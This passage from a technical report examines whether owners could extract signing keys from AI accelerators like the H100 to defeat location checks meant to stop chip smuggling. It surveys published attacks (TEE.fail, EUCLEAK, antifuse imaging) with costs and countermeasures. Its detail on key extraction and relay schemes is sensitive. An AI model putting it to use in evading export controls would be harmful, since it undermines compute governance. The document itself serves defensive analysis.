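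Shen and Qin's attack needs no equipment. It applies to Milan, the third generation of Epyc, and assumes control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which an owner always has. Shen and Qin took over the secure processor through a flaw that AMD had listed in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. AMD had since issued new firmware with a higher version number, but the permanent start-up code still accepted the old firmware. The researchers then obtained S because AMD had prevented firmware from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly prevented it from writing to them. With S they could sign reports for any firmware version, including the newest.

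They found two methods of getting S, and both permanently change the fuses. Altering the fused secret itself might leave a processor unable to sign correctly. A smuggler could accept that, because the decoy would do the signing.

They reported the route into the secure processor in January 2026 and the extraction of S in April. AMD published a security brief about the route. It replied to the April report that its internal expert did not think any action was necessary, because the attack begins with a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. The earlier disclosure does little to protect anyone who relies on the key, because an owner can reinstall the flawed firmware.

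### Faults in an Nvidia chip

Nvidia's own start-up code has failed in a different product line. Tegra chips combine a CPU and a GPU for use in cars and in small devices such as game consoles. In 2018 Kate Temkin and other researchers disclosed a software flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Tegra X1, which the Nintendo Switch uses. Nvidia could fix the flaw in chips it had not yet made, but not in those customers already had.

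In 2021 Otto Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked the later Tegra X2, which Tesla and Mercedes-Benz have used in cars. They disturbed its supply voltage with inexpensive equipment to reactivate a hidden start-up program that Nvidia uses for testing and disables with fuses before sale. This gave them full control of the chip, as well as keys for decrypting later firmware. Those keys do not sign attestation reports, so the team did not copy an identity key, but an attacker with that much control can look for other secrets.

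Both Tegra chips are older than the H100, and Nvidia has since worked on this problem. The Hopper slides mentioned earlier list countermeasures against fault injection, and Buhren and Krachenfels describe an Nvidia patent for circuits that watch one another's supply voltage and raise an alarm. They consider the idea promising but warn that some disturbances might cause errors without triggering the alarm. An attacker can also inject faults with electromagnetic pulses, which require no connection to the power supply.

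### Security chips that leak while they sign

Even a chip with perfect start-up code can reveal its private key when it uses the key to sign. In Schnorr's scheme, s = k + ex, where s and e are public, k is a random number chosen for each signature, and x is the private key. Anyone who learns k for one signature can therefore compute x. An attacker can also recover x from a little information about the k used in each of many signatures.

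In TPM-Fail (2019), Daniel Moghimi and colleagues extracted private keys from Trusted Platform Modules by timing their signatures. The follow-up design for location verification would store a chip's certificates in this component. Intel's firmware version and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics both signed slightly faster when k, the secret number generated for each signature, began with several zeros. By picking out the fast signatures, the researchers learned enough about different values of k to find the one private key x that fitted them all.

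The attack required no special equipment and did not harm the device. Someone with access to the computer could recover a key from Intel's module in 4 to 20 minutes. The team also recovered a server's key over a fast network in about five hours. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, an international security certification. Intel released a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version.

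This is awkward for a location check, because the landmark requests signatures and records exactly how long they take. If a chip's signing time varied with k, its owner could take the same measurements more precisely from the host CPU next to it. A chip that always took the same time to sign would avoid this leak and leave less slack for the relay attacks described earlier.

EUCLEAK showed in 2024 that a chip can leak its private key even if its signing time looks fixed from outside. Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab measured the electromagnetic emissions of an Infineon security chip inside a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. The time taken by one step of the signing calculation varied slightly with a secret value. Roche needed about $11,000 of equipment, a few minutes of measurements and roughly a day of computing to recover the private key. He had to remove the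 YubiKey's plastic case, but the chip kept working. Yubico, which makes the device, had already replaced Infineon's code in new models, but owners cannot update older ones. Infineon prepared a fix for its code.

The same weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certification evaluations. Those evaluations include side-channel tests, which the H100's certification level does not require.

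Another way to extract a key is to measure the chip's power use. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) argues that Intel's SGX has no protection against this, so it is reasonable to assume that someone with physical access could extract its signing key. This is an inference from the design, not a demonstration, but it puts the burden on the maker to prove that the key is safe.

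### TEE.fail and encrypted memory

The cheapest recent attacks on up-to-date server processors intercept memory traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the researchers first disclosed in October 2025. SGX, TDX and SEV create protected areas called trusted execution environments (TEEs). Server processors encrypt most of a TEE's contents and keep them in ordinary memory modules outside the chip. The researchers built an interposer that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic.

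They relied on the encryption being deterministic and did not break it. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times, so an observer who cannot read a value can still recognise it when it is written there again.

That is enough to find a private key, because the signing software cuts k into small pieces and fetches a value for each piece from a precomputed table. By recognising which encrypted values the software fetched, the researchers learned the pieces of k and could then compute the private key from a single signature.

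The stolen key was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key. Each processor has its own and uses it to certify attestation keys, just as an Nvidia GPU uses its device identity key. With this key, the researchers could certify attestation keys they had made themselves and sign any report they liked, on any computer. The processor had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's system rated it fully trustworthy. The attack worked even though the secret in the processor's fuses never leaked, because the processor had derived the certification key from its fused secrets and then handled the key in external memory.

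Chuang and colleagues used equipment that cost less than $1,000: old second-hand measuring instruments, tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier study had estimated the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. A defender who relies on a high cost estimate should therefore ask whether anyone has tried to do the job cheaply.

The attacker also needs control of the operating system. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. The three minutes exclude building the interposer and working out how Intel spreads data across memory modules, which an attacker has to do only once for each type of server. After the attack, the attacker can remove the interposer and keep using the server.

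TEE.fail followed two similar attacks in September 2025. WireTap took an SGX signing key from a server with older DDR4 memory, in under 45 minutes and with less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Battering RAM made two addresses refer to the same place in memory and used this to extract secrets. TEE.fail extended interception to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

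On AMD's newest Epyc processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program in a customer's protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key, which belongs to the secure processor. Keeping the signer away from main memory seems to have helped protect the attestation key.

None of the makers has offered a full remedy. AMD ruled out any mitigation in its security bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because its threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel (2025) also repeated that such attacks are out of scope. It told the researchers that new microcode cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, and told Goodin that stronger protection would significantly raise the cost of running servers. Nvidia said that physical security and features such as Intel's TDX reduce the risk to GPUs. Goodin also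 found that Nvidia claims its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", which is more than Nvidia promises in its own white paper.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because the encryption changed with every write. But it covered only a few hundred megabytes of memory, and protecting a server's terabytes in the same way would slow the server down.

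The researchers also suggest verifying the processor's location. Some networks now accept only processors they know are in secure data centres. Intel similarly suggests that a platform's owner identify its machines' certificates, so that others can judge how well the owner protects the machines. This works when a reputable cloud company vouches for its own building. It does not help against a smuggler, who would be vouching for the decoy, and timed replies do not help either once the smuggler has the key.

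### A genuine report from somebody else's GPU

TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's attestation, but without extracting a key from a GPU. An Nvidia GPU's report is not tied to a particular virtual machine, so Chuang and colleagues took a report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. They did not need to own that GPU. They then ran two AI applications without protection while users received valid reports.

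The GPU had signed the report, and its private key never left the chip. For each new challenge, the attackers would have to get a new signature from that GPU or another genuine one. Someone with a copy of the key could sign challenges indefinitely, even if the GPU were switched off. Borrowing the report is therefore a form of relay attack, and a landmark that timed the GPU's signature would measure the delay.

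The danger is greater if the landmark accepts the CPU's signature in place of the GPU's. Customers already use CPU and GPU reports together. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a protected virtual machine and an H100 or B200 in one process, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes pairing an Intel TDX report with one from the GPU. A designer of location checks might be tempted to time the CPU's signature, since the CPU already runs the network connection, and accept the GPU's report later.

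Under that scheme, a smuggler could extract the CPU's key with equipment worth less than $1,000 and move the entire server to Shenzhen. An ordinary computer in Johor would answer the timed challenge with the copied CPU key, and the GPU in Shenzhen would supply a genuine report, which the scheme does not time.

The smuggler would also have fewer keys to copy. If 10,000 GPUs are in servers of eight, with one CPU key per server, the smuggler would have to extract 1,250 keys instead of 10,000. If the landmark did not check which GPUs belonged with which CPU, one key might be enough for all 10,000 GPUs.

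Nvidia could tie each GPU report to a particular virtual machine. That would stop people from borrowing a stranger's GPU, but the smuggler owns the GPU in Shenzhen and could have it sign a report tied to the forged CPU identity. The remedy is again to time the GPU's own signature.

### What carries over to AI accelerators?

The table compares the attacks by the source of the leak and by what the maker could do for chips it had already sold.

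| Attack | Equipment | Source of the leak | Remedy for existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow and SGAxe, Intel | None | Cache that the signer shared with other programs | New microcode and new keys |
| AMD secure processor, 2019 | None | Firmware flaw | New firmware, but no replacement for stolen keys |
| AMD secure processor, 2021 | About $42 | Start-up code under a voltage fault | None announced |
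| AMD secure processor, 2026 | None | Start-up code and writable fuses | No action planned on the extraction itself |
| TPM-Fail | None | Signing time | New firmware from Intel |
| EUCLEAK | About $11,000 | Emissions during signing | None for older YubiKeys |
| TEE.fail, Intel | Under $1,000 | Keys in external memory with deterministic encryption | None |

Foreshadow and SGAxe would not transfer directly to an H100 if the published descriptions of the chip are right. Both attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same cores as the code that signs with the key, and an H100 appears to reserve its device identity key for a separate security processor.

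TEE.fail's interception would not transfer directly to an H100 either, because the chip's main memory is inside the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer. An accelerator that used separate memory modules for its security processor would lose this protection.

Software can sometimes reach GPU memory without any tapping. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that uses Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. On a workstation GPU, the attackers gained access to the whole memory and recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 runs, although the key typically stayed in memory for only about 0.6 ms. That key was not the GPU's own, but the result would matter for location checks if a GPU ever placed its attestation key in that memory. Gu and colleagues mention that keys for protecting data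 in transit may remain there, but those keys cannot sign a location reply.

The attacks on AMD's secure processor, Tegra, the Trusted Platform Modules and the YubiKey are more worrying because they did not depend on shared caches or external memory. Any chip that signs for itself has start-up code, a power supply and a calculation that uses the private key. Mistakes in permanent start-up code are especially serious because the maker cannot correct them in chips already sold. Side-channel attacks are also easier for an owner, who can leave the rest of the GPU idle to reduce interference and request as many signatures as the measurements require.

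These attacks might not work on an H100, because they relied on a specific gap in the protection of AMD's fuses and a specific error in Infineon's code, and Nvidia may have avoided both. But AMD designed its versioned keys to fix the problem that researchers exposed in 2019, and researchers have since twice obtained the secret those keys are derived from. Putting the key in a separate processor blocks some attacks, but the processor itself could still be vulnerable.

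### No published extraction from a data-centre GPU

Nobody seems to have publicly reported extracting the device identity key or attestation key from an H100, a Blackwell GPU or any other data-centre GPU. The research on Nvidia GPUs that Gu and colleagues cite covers electromagnetic leaks, weak separation between users, cache leaks and ways of running unauthorised code. These attacks mostly target the data and programs of people who share a GPU.

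The H100 has been on sale for about four years, longer than the roughly three years researchers took to extract attestation keys from SGX and SEV after each was introduced. This is only slightly encouraging, because researchers have had less reason and less opportunity to attack the H100's key. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so few university groups can risk damaging one, and the secrecy of Nvidia's firmware makes an attack take longer to prepare. Researchers could also fool Nvidia's attestation without the key by borrowing a genuine report, as TEE.fail did.

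Flaws also often exist for years before anyone publishes an attack that uses them. AMD listed the flaw in its start-up code in 2021, and Shen and Qin say they were the first to show how to exploit it, in 2026. The weakness behind EUCLEAK went unnoticed for 14 years in chips that specialists were paid to test. A smuggler or a state that found a similar weakness in a GPU would have good reason not to publish it.

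The lack of a report would be much stronger evidence that the H100 resists these attacks if a skilled team had spent months attacking its security processor with voltage faults and side-channel measurements and published its failure. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

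## Can a laboratory that opens the chip read its key?

Laboratories have opened security chips and microcontrollers and read the secrets inside. Researchers attacked one microcontroller in 2024, and the work would cost roughly $3,000 per chip. Nobody seems to have published such a result for an AI accelerator. The method most likely to work on one would destroy the chip, so a smuggler who extracted the key could no longer use that GPU.

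### What the tools can see and change

Attackers who open a chip use the same equipment as a failure-analysis laboratory:

- An *electron microscope* can show details a few nanometres across (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). It shows only the surface, so technicians first have to remove the layers above the part they want to see.
- A *focused ion beam* scans the chip with charged atoms, usually gallium. At low power it produces an image in which brightness depends on electric charge. At higher power it can cut a wire or add a new one, which changes what the chip does.
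- A *laser scanning microscope* looks through the back of the chip. Layers of metal wiring cover the front, but the back is plain silicon, and infrared light passes through silicon. As *Chypnosis* (2025) explains, a transistor that is on affects the reflected light and one that is off hardly does, so an image can show which bits are ones and which are zeros.
- A *microprobe* is a very fine needle that touches one of the chip's internal wires and records the signals on it.

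A key in the fuses is *at rest*. It stays there when the power is off, so a laboratory can look for it in a chip that no longer works. When the chip signs something, the key is *in use* and travels along internal wires into registers, the small memories a processor uses for calculations. Reading it there requires keeping the chip running, which is harder but may leave the chip working afterwards.

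### Reading fuses with the power off

Some fuses are easy to read. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) compares the main types. Some are metal strips that the factory cuts with a laser, and an ordinary microscope can show the cuts. Others use a strong current to break a tiny wire or push metal along it, and an electron microscope can show the damage once technicians have removed the layers above.

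Antifuses had a much better reputation for security. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage breaks through a layer that can be as thin as 1 nm. The damage is too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope. A laboratory could cut out each bit and examine it with a more powerful type of microscope. One company quoted slightly over $3,000 per sample for this, so a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars. Synopsys, which designs antifuse memory, advertised that reading even a few bits by physical attack was "virtually impossible".

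Zonenberg and his colleagues at the security company IOActive found a cheaper way to read stored bits. They attacked the RP2350, a microcontroller that TSMC makes for Raspberry Pi on a 40 nm process. Raspberry Pi had offered a reward for attacks on the chip. The researchers removed the chip's upper layers and scanned its antifuses with an ion beam. Ones and zeros held their charge differently, so they appeared as clearly different shades of grey. Once the chip was prepared, reading 2,048 pairs of bits took about an hour.

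The researchers needed two test chips and about three days in the laboratory to work out how the memory was arranged. Their white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the whole method, then one to two days for each chip. A single target chip could be enough, but according to the paper, a real attacker would probably get several in case one is damaged. One preparation technique the researchers tried erased the data by turning every bit into a one. The successful technique kept the data but destroyed the chip.

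The result was incomplete because two antifuses share each contact that the beam makes visible. A dark contact means that both bits are zero, but a bright one means only that at least one bit is one. If the key occupies one side of each pair and the other side is blank, the image reveals the whole key. Zonenberg and colleagues expect this layout to be common in real products. If both sides hold random data, about three contacts in four will be bright, and a 256-bit key is still far too hard to guess. Raspberry Pi's customers can hide a key by storing the opposite bit beside each key bit, which makes every contact bright. The researchers think someone will probably find a way to read the two sides separately.

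Raspberry Pi did not dispute the result. In *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, it describes the work as painstaking and expensive and lists the weakness among those its revised chip does not fix.

### Watching a key in use

In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran Flylogic, described an attack on a running Infineon security chip that some computers used as their Trusted Platform Module. According to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010), Tarnovsky bought samples for pennies apiece and took them apart layer by layer to map the circuits. He then used a focused ion beam to get past the wire mesh protecting an intact chip, and monitored the processor core, where the data had to be unencrypted. He said he could get all the keys and secrets on the chip.

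Redmondmag reports that Tarnovsky's project took six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially, and that he could then attack another chip in six or seven hours. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) says the project took about nine months. The chip had to keep working while Tarnovsky listened, but neither the press reports nor Infineon established whether it could have been put back into a computer. According to a news story quoted in *Hardware TPM Hacked*, a post by BiggerIsBetter on the technology forum Slashdot, Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible and that independent tests had found it would require a very high level of skill.

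Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, used a laser microscope so they did not have to touch any wires. To automate the slow work of finding the key, they put random keys into a chip, made an image after each one, and trained neural networks to predict the key from the image. The networks learned where each bit was and what a one looked like in the image without any information about the chip's layout.

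The attack worked on three chips: a 180 nm microcontroller and two FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer can configure. The older FPGA was a 60 nm chip, and the newest of the three was a 20 nm FPGA that kept a 256-bit key in battery-powered memory. With enough images, the networks predicted key bits with up to 100% accuracy. The chips survived hundreds of scans. Krachenfels and colleagues also recovered some bits that they had split into two random-looking halves, a common way to protect a key from measurement.

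However, the researchers had chosen the keys themselves and did not try the trained networks on a second chip with an unknown key. They expect this would work because chips of the same model have the same layout. They concede that the method cannot extract a key from one-time programmable memory, because the attacker cannot load different keys to train on. That is a serious obstacle for an H100, whose identity key is in fuses. Its attestation key seems to change with the firmware, but the owner does not know the new key either, so they could not label the images for training.

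A laboratory could still search for the key by hand, checking each candidate by computing its public key and comparing that with the one in the chip's certificate. But the key has to stay in place for the whole scan, which took between 2 and 13 minutes in these experiments. A chip that signs in a millisecond and then erases its registers would leave almost no time for a scan, unless the attacker could freeze it at the right moment. Krachenfels and colleagues note that some cryptographic circuits leave the key in their registers until the power goes off.

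In a related attack, linear code extraction, the attacker makes a processor read out its memory in order and records the contents from its internal wires. *Lightweight Countermeasures Against Original Linear Code Extraction Attacks on a RISC-V Core* (Gousselot, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) covers ways to protect a processor against this attack. The paper concerns program code, so it is less direct evidence about keys than the other cases. Thomas's earlier slides, *Advanced IC Reverse Engineering Techniques* (2015), describe such an attack on a modern smart card. The card's designers had hidden the important wires in a dense block of logic, but this did not help once the attacker had mapped the whole block.

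| Attack | Process | Equipment | Time | Chips used | Result | State of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky, Infineon security chip | Not reported | Ion beam and needles | Six to nine months, then 6–7 hours per chip | Many cheap samples | Keys and code, by his account | Running during the attack |
| Krachenfels and colleagues, FPGA key memory | 20 nm | Laser microscope | 2 minutes per image, 20 hours in total | One | 256-bit key | Working |
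| The same team, microcontroller | 180 nm | Laser microscope | 13 minutes per image, 94 to 178 hours in total | One | 512-bit key | Working |
| The same team, FPGA registers | 60 nm | Laser microscope | 3 minutes per image, 25 hours in total | One | 16 bits | Working |
| Zonenberg and colleagues, RP2350 | 40 nm | Ion beam | One to two weeks, then 1–2 days per chip | Two to learn the layout, then at least one per key | Bits in combined pairs | Destroyed |

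### What does the laboratory work cost?

An attacker can rent most of this equipment by the hour.

| Equipment | To buy | To rent |
|---|---|---|
| Focused ion beam | Several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run | About $200 an hour at a university, plus $165 for a member of staff |
| Laser microscope of the kind Krachenfels and colleagues used | About $1 million | About $300 an hour with an operator |
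| Simpler laser microscope that only heats the transistors | About $100,000 | No rate given |
| Machine for thinning a chip from the back | About £5,000, according to Courbon (2018) | No rate given |

Older equipment can be cheaper. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* puts the price of the type of microscope used in Tarnovsky's attack at about $70,000.

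At the university rates, reading one RP2350 would cost roughly $2,800, made up of $1,320 for eight hours of staff time for preparation and $1,460 for four hours on the ion beam with an operator. The bit-by-bit method would have cost at least 180 times as much, but as with TEE.fail's interposer, the estimate fell when someone looked for a cheaper method.

Laser attacks cost more to prepare but could be very cheap to repeat. Krachenfels and colleagues estimate that the training images cost $509 for the 20 nm FPGA and $6,500 to $52,000 for the microcontroller, depending on how much unrelated data was in its memory. One two-minute image of another FPGA would then cost about $10 in microscope time.

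These prices do not apply directly to an H100, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of what extracting its key would cost. Even if someone could attack an H100 as quickly as Tarnovsky attacked his later chips, at 6.5 hours each, 10,000 chips would take 65,000 hours, or about four and a half months on twenty ion-beam machines running day and night. At the university rates, the work would cost about $2,400 per chip, close to the $2,000 assumed in the earlier break-even example. The chips would also have to survive the attack.

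### Would these methods work on an H100?

Experts disagree about how well an accelerator's small features protect its key. James Petrie, a hardware-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the silicon die, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel write that attackers might be able to extract such keys with ion beams and laser microscopes, citing Gousselot et al. and Krachenfels et al.

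AI Frontiers and Tee and Happel disagree less than they appear to. AI Frontiers adds that the need for highly specialised tools may not deter a motivated attacker, while Tee and Happel claim only that extraction is possible. Neither presents a test on an accelerator. An attacker also needs only to read the key, not to remove it from the die.

**Feature size.** TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process, whose transistors are far smaller than those of any chip in the table. Their size matters a great deal for reading a key in use. The laser spot in Krachenfels and colleagues' experiments was about 1,000 nm wide. A special lens can resolve details of about 200 nm, which they report is enough for some work on 10 nm chips, but the registers of an H100 are probably smaller still. They suggest neural networks might separate the overlapping signals of several small memory cells, though they had not tried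 it.

Small feature sizes give fuses less protection, because designers cannot shrink a fuse as much as an ordinary transistor. A fuse has to withstand the high voltage or current that programs it. Each antifuse cell in the RP2350 is about 571 by 438 nm, more than ten times the process's nominal 40 nm in each direction. Other memory cells can also be unexpectedly large. Those that held the key in the 20 nm FPGA measured about 2,800 by 3,100 nm, larger than those in the 180 nm microcontroller. An H100's fuses are therefore probably much larger than its logic transistors, although Nvidia has not published their type or size.

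Zonenberg and colleagues argue that their method should apply broadly to antifuses from other factories and on other processes. The physics supports this claim, but they demonstrated the method only at 40 nm. If Nvidia uses fuses that work by breaking a wire, an attacker might need only an electron microscope. Laboratories have examined fairly small transistors this way. For example, *TroLL* (2023) cites a 2021 conference paper on extracting the design of the transistor layers in a 14 nm chip.

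Nvidia mounts the H100 face down, which makes a laser attack easier. The back of the silicon faces the cooler, so someone who removes the cooler can aim a laser at the transistors without the wiring in the way. The 20 nm FPGA had a similar package, and Krachenfels and colleagues did not have to prepare it at all. They mention coatings that could block the light and detect tampering, but in 2021 they knew of none ready for mass production.

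An H100 can draw 700 watts and needs its cooler for normal work, but the cooler would block a laser microscope. An attacker using one would have to keep the chip cool some other way, perhaps by leaving most of it idle while the small security processor signs. Nobody seems to have published an attempt. A laboratory reading fuses doesn't have this problem, since the chip can be off.

The die is also huge, about 814 square millimetres compared with 5.5 for the RP2350, which makes it harder to polish evenly. But only the area with the fuses has to be in good condition, and in the RP2350 that area was less than a tenth of a square millimetre.

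A large die also gives the attacker more places to search. In *Modulation to the Rescue*, Saß, Seifert and colleagues (2023) calculated that aiming a fault-inducing laser at every position on a 96-square-millimetre Intel chip would take 111 days, at a tenth of a second per position. They then cut the search area by 90% to 98% by finding which parts of the chip responded to changes in one power supply. They did not extract a key. At the same speed, searching an H100 would take more than two and a half years, or between three weeks and three months with a similar reduction. Because every H100 has the same layout, an attacker would have to do this search only once.

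Fuses may be easier to find than a particular circuit, because memory has a regular pattern that stands out under a microscope. Their contents could be harder to interpret than the RP2350's, because researchers could write test patterns into blank RP2350 chips, whereas Nvidia programs an H100's identity key before selling it. If the fuses hold the private key itself, an attacker could still test different arrangements of the bits against the public key. If they hold an encrypted key, or a secret from which the chip derives the key, the attacker must also work out how the chip decrypts or derives it.

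The H100's main memory sits beside the die in the same package, with thousands of tiny connections between them. A laboratory that only wants to read the fuses can throw the memory away, but an attacker who wants the GPU to work afterwards has to leave all of these connections intact.

A well-equipped laboratory could probably read the fuses of an H100 that it was willing to destroy, given enough chips to practise on. Reading a key from a running H100 and returning the chip to service looks much harder, so Petrie's argument is stronger for that case. Tee and Happel's is stronger for the fuses, but the two sources they cite are mainly about data in use, and the RP2350 result would have supported their argument better.

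### What is a destroyed chip good for?

An attack that destroys a chip could still help a smuggler divert a different one. The smuggler could buy a failed GPU, read its key, and pass it off as the key of a working GPU in the Johor data centre, then send the working GPU to Shenzhen. This would work only if the landmark accepted the key of any genuine chip. A registry of the chips that belong in Johor would expose the swap.

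An attacker gains more from destroying a chip if it holds a secret shared across its class. Krachenfels and colleagues consider this the main reason to put so much effort into one device, since many manufacturers give every product the same firmware decryption key. Such a key cannot sign a location reply, but it would let an attacker read the firmware and look for mistakes. A shared secret that protects or generates identity keys would be far more useful to an attacker.

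A laboratory can also destroy some chips to find a design flaw, then exploit that flaw in others without damaging them. Tarnovsky took apart cheap samples before attacking an intact chip, and told CBS News that his technique would work on the whole family of Infineon chips that share the design. Ginet, of the reverse-engineering company Texplained, claims more broadly in eeNews Europe's *Stepping up security in chip design* that an attacker who has completely mapped a chip can always find a way around its shield, though it may take several attempts. Texplained sells a different kind of protection, so it has a commercial reason to doubt shields.

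The permanent start-up code would be an obvious target. Chips often store such code in the pattern of their circuits, and Zonenberg and colleagues point out that video-game enthusiasts routinely recover code from old chips by photographing them. The attacks on AMD and Tegra processors described earlier show how useful a mistake in this code can be to an attacker.

A flaw in a chip can make extraction much cheaper. In the same competition, another entrant read the RP2350's fuse contents by briefly disturbing the chip's power, without an ion beam. Raspberry Pi has since fixed the flaw, which was in how the memory behaves when it loses power during a read.

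For someone with many H100s, ruining a few to find such a flaw would be a small expense. At $30,000 each, ten would cost $300,000, or $30 per chip in a large shipment of 10,000.

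## How could chips be built to protect the key better?

Makers could protect an accelerator's key with methods that smart cards and bank security modules already use. Each method stops only some attacks, so a chip would need several at once. Nobody seems to have tested such a combination on a chip as large and hot as an H100.

### Protections inside the chip

Masking makes a chip's power use and radio emissions reveal less about its private key. In Schnorr's scheme, the chip computes s = k + ex, where x is the private key. A masked circuit picks a new random number a for each signature, sets b = x − a, and adds ea and then eb to k. The result is the same, because ea + eb = ex, but the signing step never handles x. A measurement of a or b alone reveals nothing about x, so an attacker has to combine measurements of both, and the noise in each makes this much harder. As a rule of thumb, if the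 noise is 100 times as strong as the signal, splitting x in two multiplies the number of signatures the attacker needs by about 100. The random k needs similar protection.

However, an owner can collect signatures quickly. At one per millisecond, 100 million signatures take 28 hours. The chip could also limit how often it signs. With a limit of 1,000 a day, which should be plenty for location checks, even a million signatures would take nearly three years. The count would have to survive a restart, otherwise the owner could reset it by switching the chip off and on. Such a limit does not help if the leak is severe, as in TEE.fail, where one signature was enough to recover the key.

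Detectors help defend against fault injection and lasers by monitoring the supply voltage, the clock or the light reaching the silicon. If a reading is abnormal, the chip stops or erases its keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also suggest sensors for radiation, temperature and the rate of temperature change. They suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system at one point. Detectors can still be too slow. *Chypnosis*, the 2025 paper on laser imaging, describes cutting the voltage so abruptly that the chip's clock stops before the sensors respond, while the registers keep their contents, which creates the pause a laser microscope needs.

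A metal shield is a mesh of fine wires over the front of the chip. If a needle or an ion beam breaks a wire, the chip erases its secrets. Tarnovsky got past a mesh in 2010. On an H100, a mesh also wouldn't stop a laser, because the laser reaches the transistors through the back of the chip.

Other measures protect the stored key. Encrypting the fuses, as Intel does, forces an attacker to find the decryption key as well. A maker could also split the private key into several random numbers that add up to it and store them in different parts of the die. An attacker who reads all but one of them learns nothing about the key. If a laboratory can read each area 90% of the time, it recovers a key split across five areas only 59% of the time. But every chip of a model has the same layout, so the laboratory only has to find the five areas once.

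### A key that is absent when the power is off

A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip regenerate a secret each time it starts instead of storing it. The usual kind uses SRAM, the fast memory found on almost every chip. An SRAM cell is a loop of two small circuits that can settle at 0 or 1. Tiny manufacturing differences between the two circuits determine which value most cells settle at, so those cells settle the same way each time the power comes on. The chip derives a key from the pattern across thousands of cells, which is different in every chip. Other PUFs measure how quickly the cells of a computer's main memory lose their charge, as *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) explains.

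Some SRAM cells are almost evenly balanced, so they start differently from one day to the next. One wrong bit gives a completely different private key, and an honest chip would then fail its location check without having moved. The chip therefore needs error correction. A simplified version uses five cells for each bit of the key:

1. In the factory, the five cells start as 10110. The key bit is 1, which the chip writes five times as 11111. It permanently stores a record of where the two patterns differ, 01001.
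2. At a later start, one cell has changed and the pattern is 10100. The chip flips the bits that the record marks and gets 11101.
3. Four of the five bits are 1, so the chip takes the key bit to be 1.

The stored record does not reveal the key bit, provided each cell is equally likely to favour 0 or 1. Five cells per bit are too few. If each cell has a 10% chance of changing at each start, a 256-bit key would be wrong almost nine times in ten, so real designs use more cells and stronger codes.

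A laboratory that examines the chip with the power off finds the correction record but not the start-up pattern. The ion-beam attack on the RP2350's fuses would therefore not reveal a key that came from a PUF. Synopsys sells an SRAM PUF that it claims has been used in hundreds of millions of certified devices. The company also sells antifuse memory combined with a PUF and an encryption circuit. An article in Semiconductor Engineering presents this combination as a defense against attackers who use ion beams to get around traditional fuse protections.

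### Cloning the unclonable

A PUF's secret has to appear whenever the chip uses it. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues copied an SRAM PUF they had built as a test. They determined the value each cell took at power-up, then used a focused ion beam to trim transistors in a second chip so that its cells took the same values. The second chip gave an identical response. Its memory also still worked, according to the group's slides for *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013).

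Anyone who knows the start-up pattern can combine it with the correction record and compute the key on an ordinary server, so a smuggler would not need a second chip like this. The important step in making a decoy is reading the pattern, which Nedospasov and colleagues did by heating transistors with a laser and measuring the small resulting currents.

*Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, a 2014 review by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, argues that the robustness of SRAM PUFs makes them less secure. Makers want the pattern to stay the same in heat and cold, but it also stays the same when somebody opens the chip. A laboratory can remove as much as 99% of the chip's thickness without changing the pattern. An attacker can also ignore the PUF and take the key from the registers that later hold it. The review concludes that if an attacker can probe the chip's wires,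 a PUF only obscures the key.

Rührmair, Schlichtmann and Burleson (2014), in *Special Session*, replied that the attacks were serious but did not doom PUFs. They accepted that cloning threatened SRAM PUFs in high-end security products, but saw it as normal for a young field to discard its weaker designs in response to attacks. They called for research into cheap PUFs that change when somebody tampers with them. Burleson had helped to propose SRAM PUFs in 2007, so he had a stake in them, but the same conference session included a talk by the cloning team.

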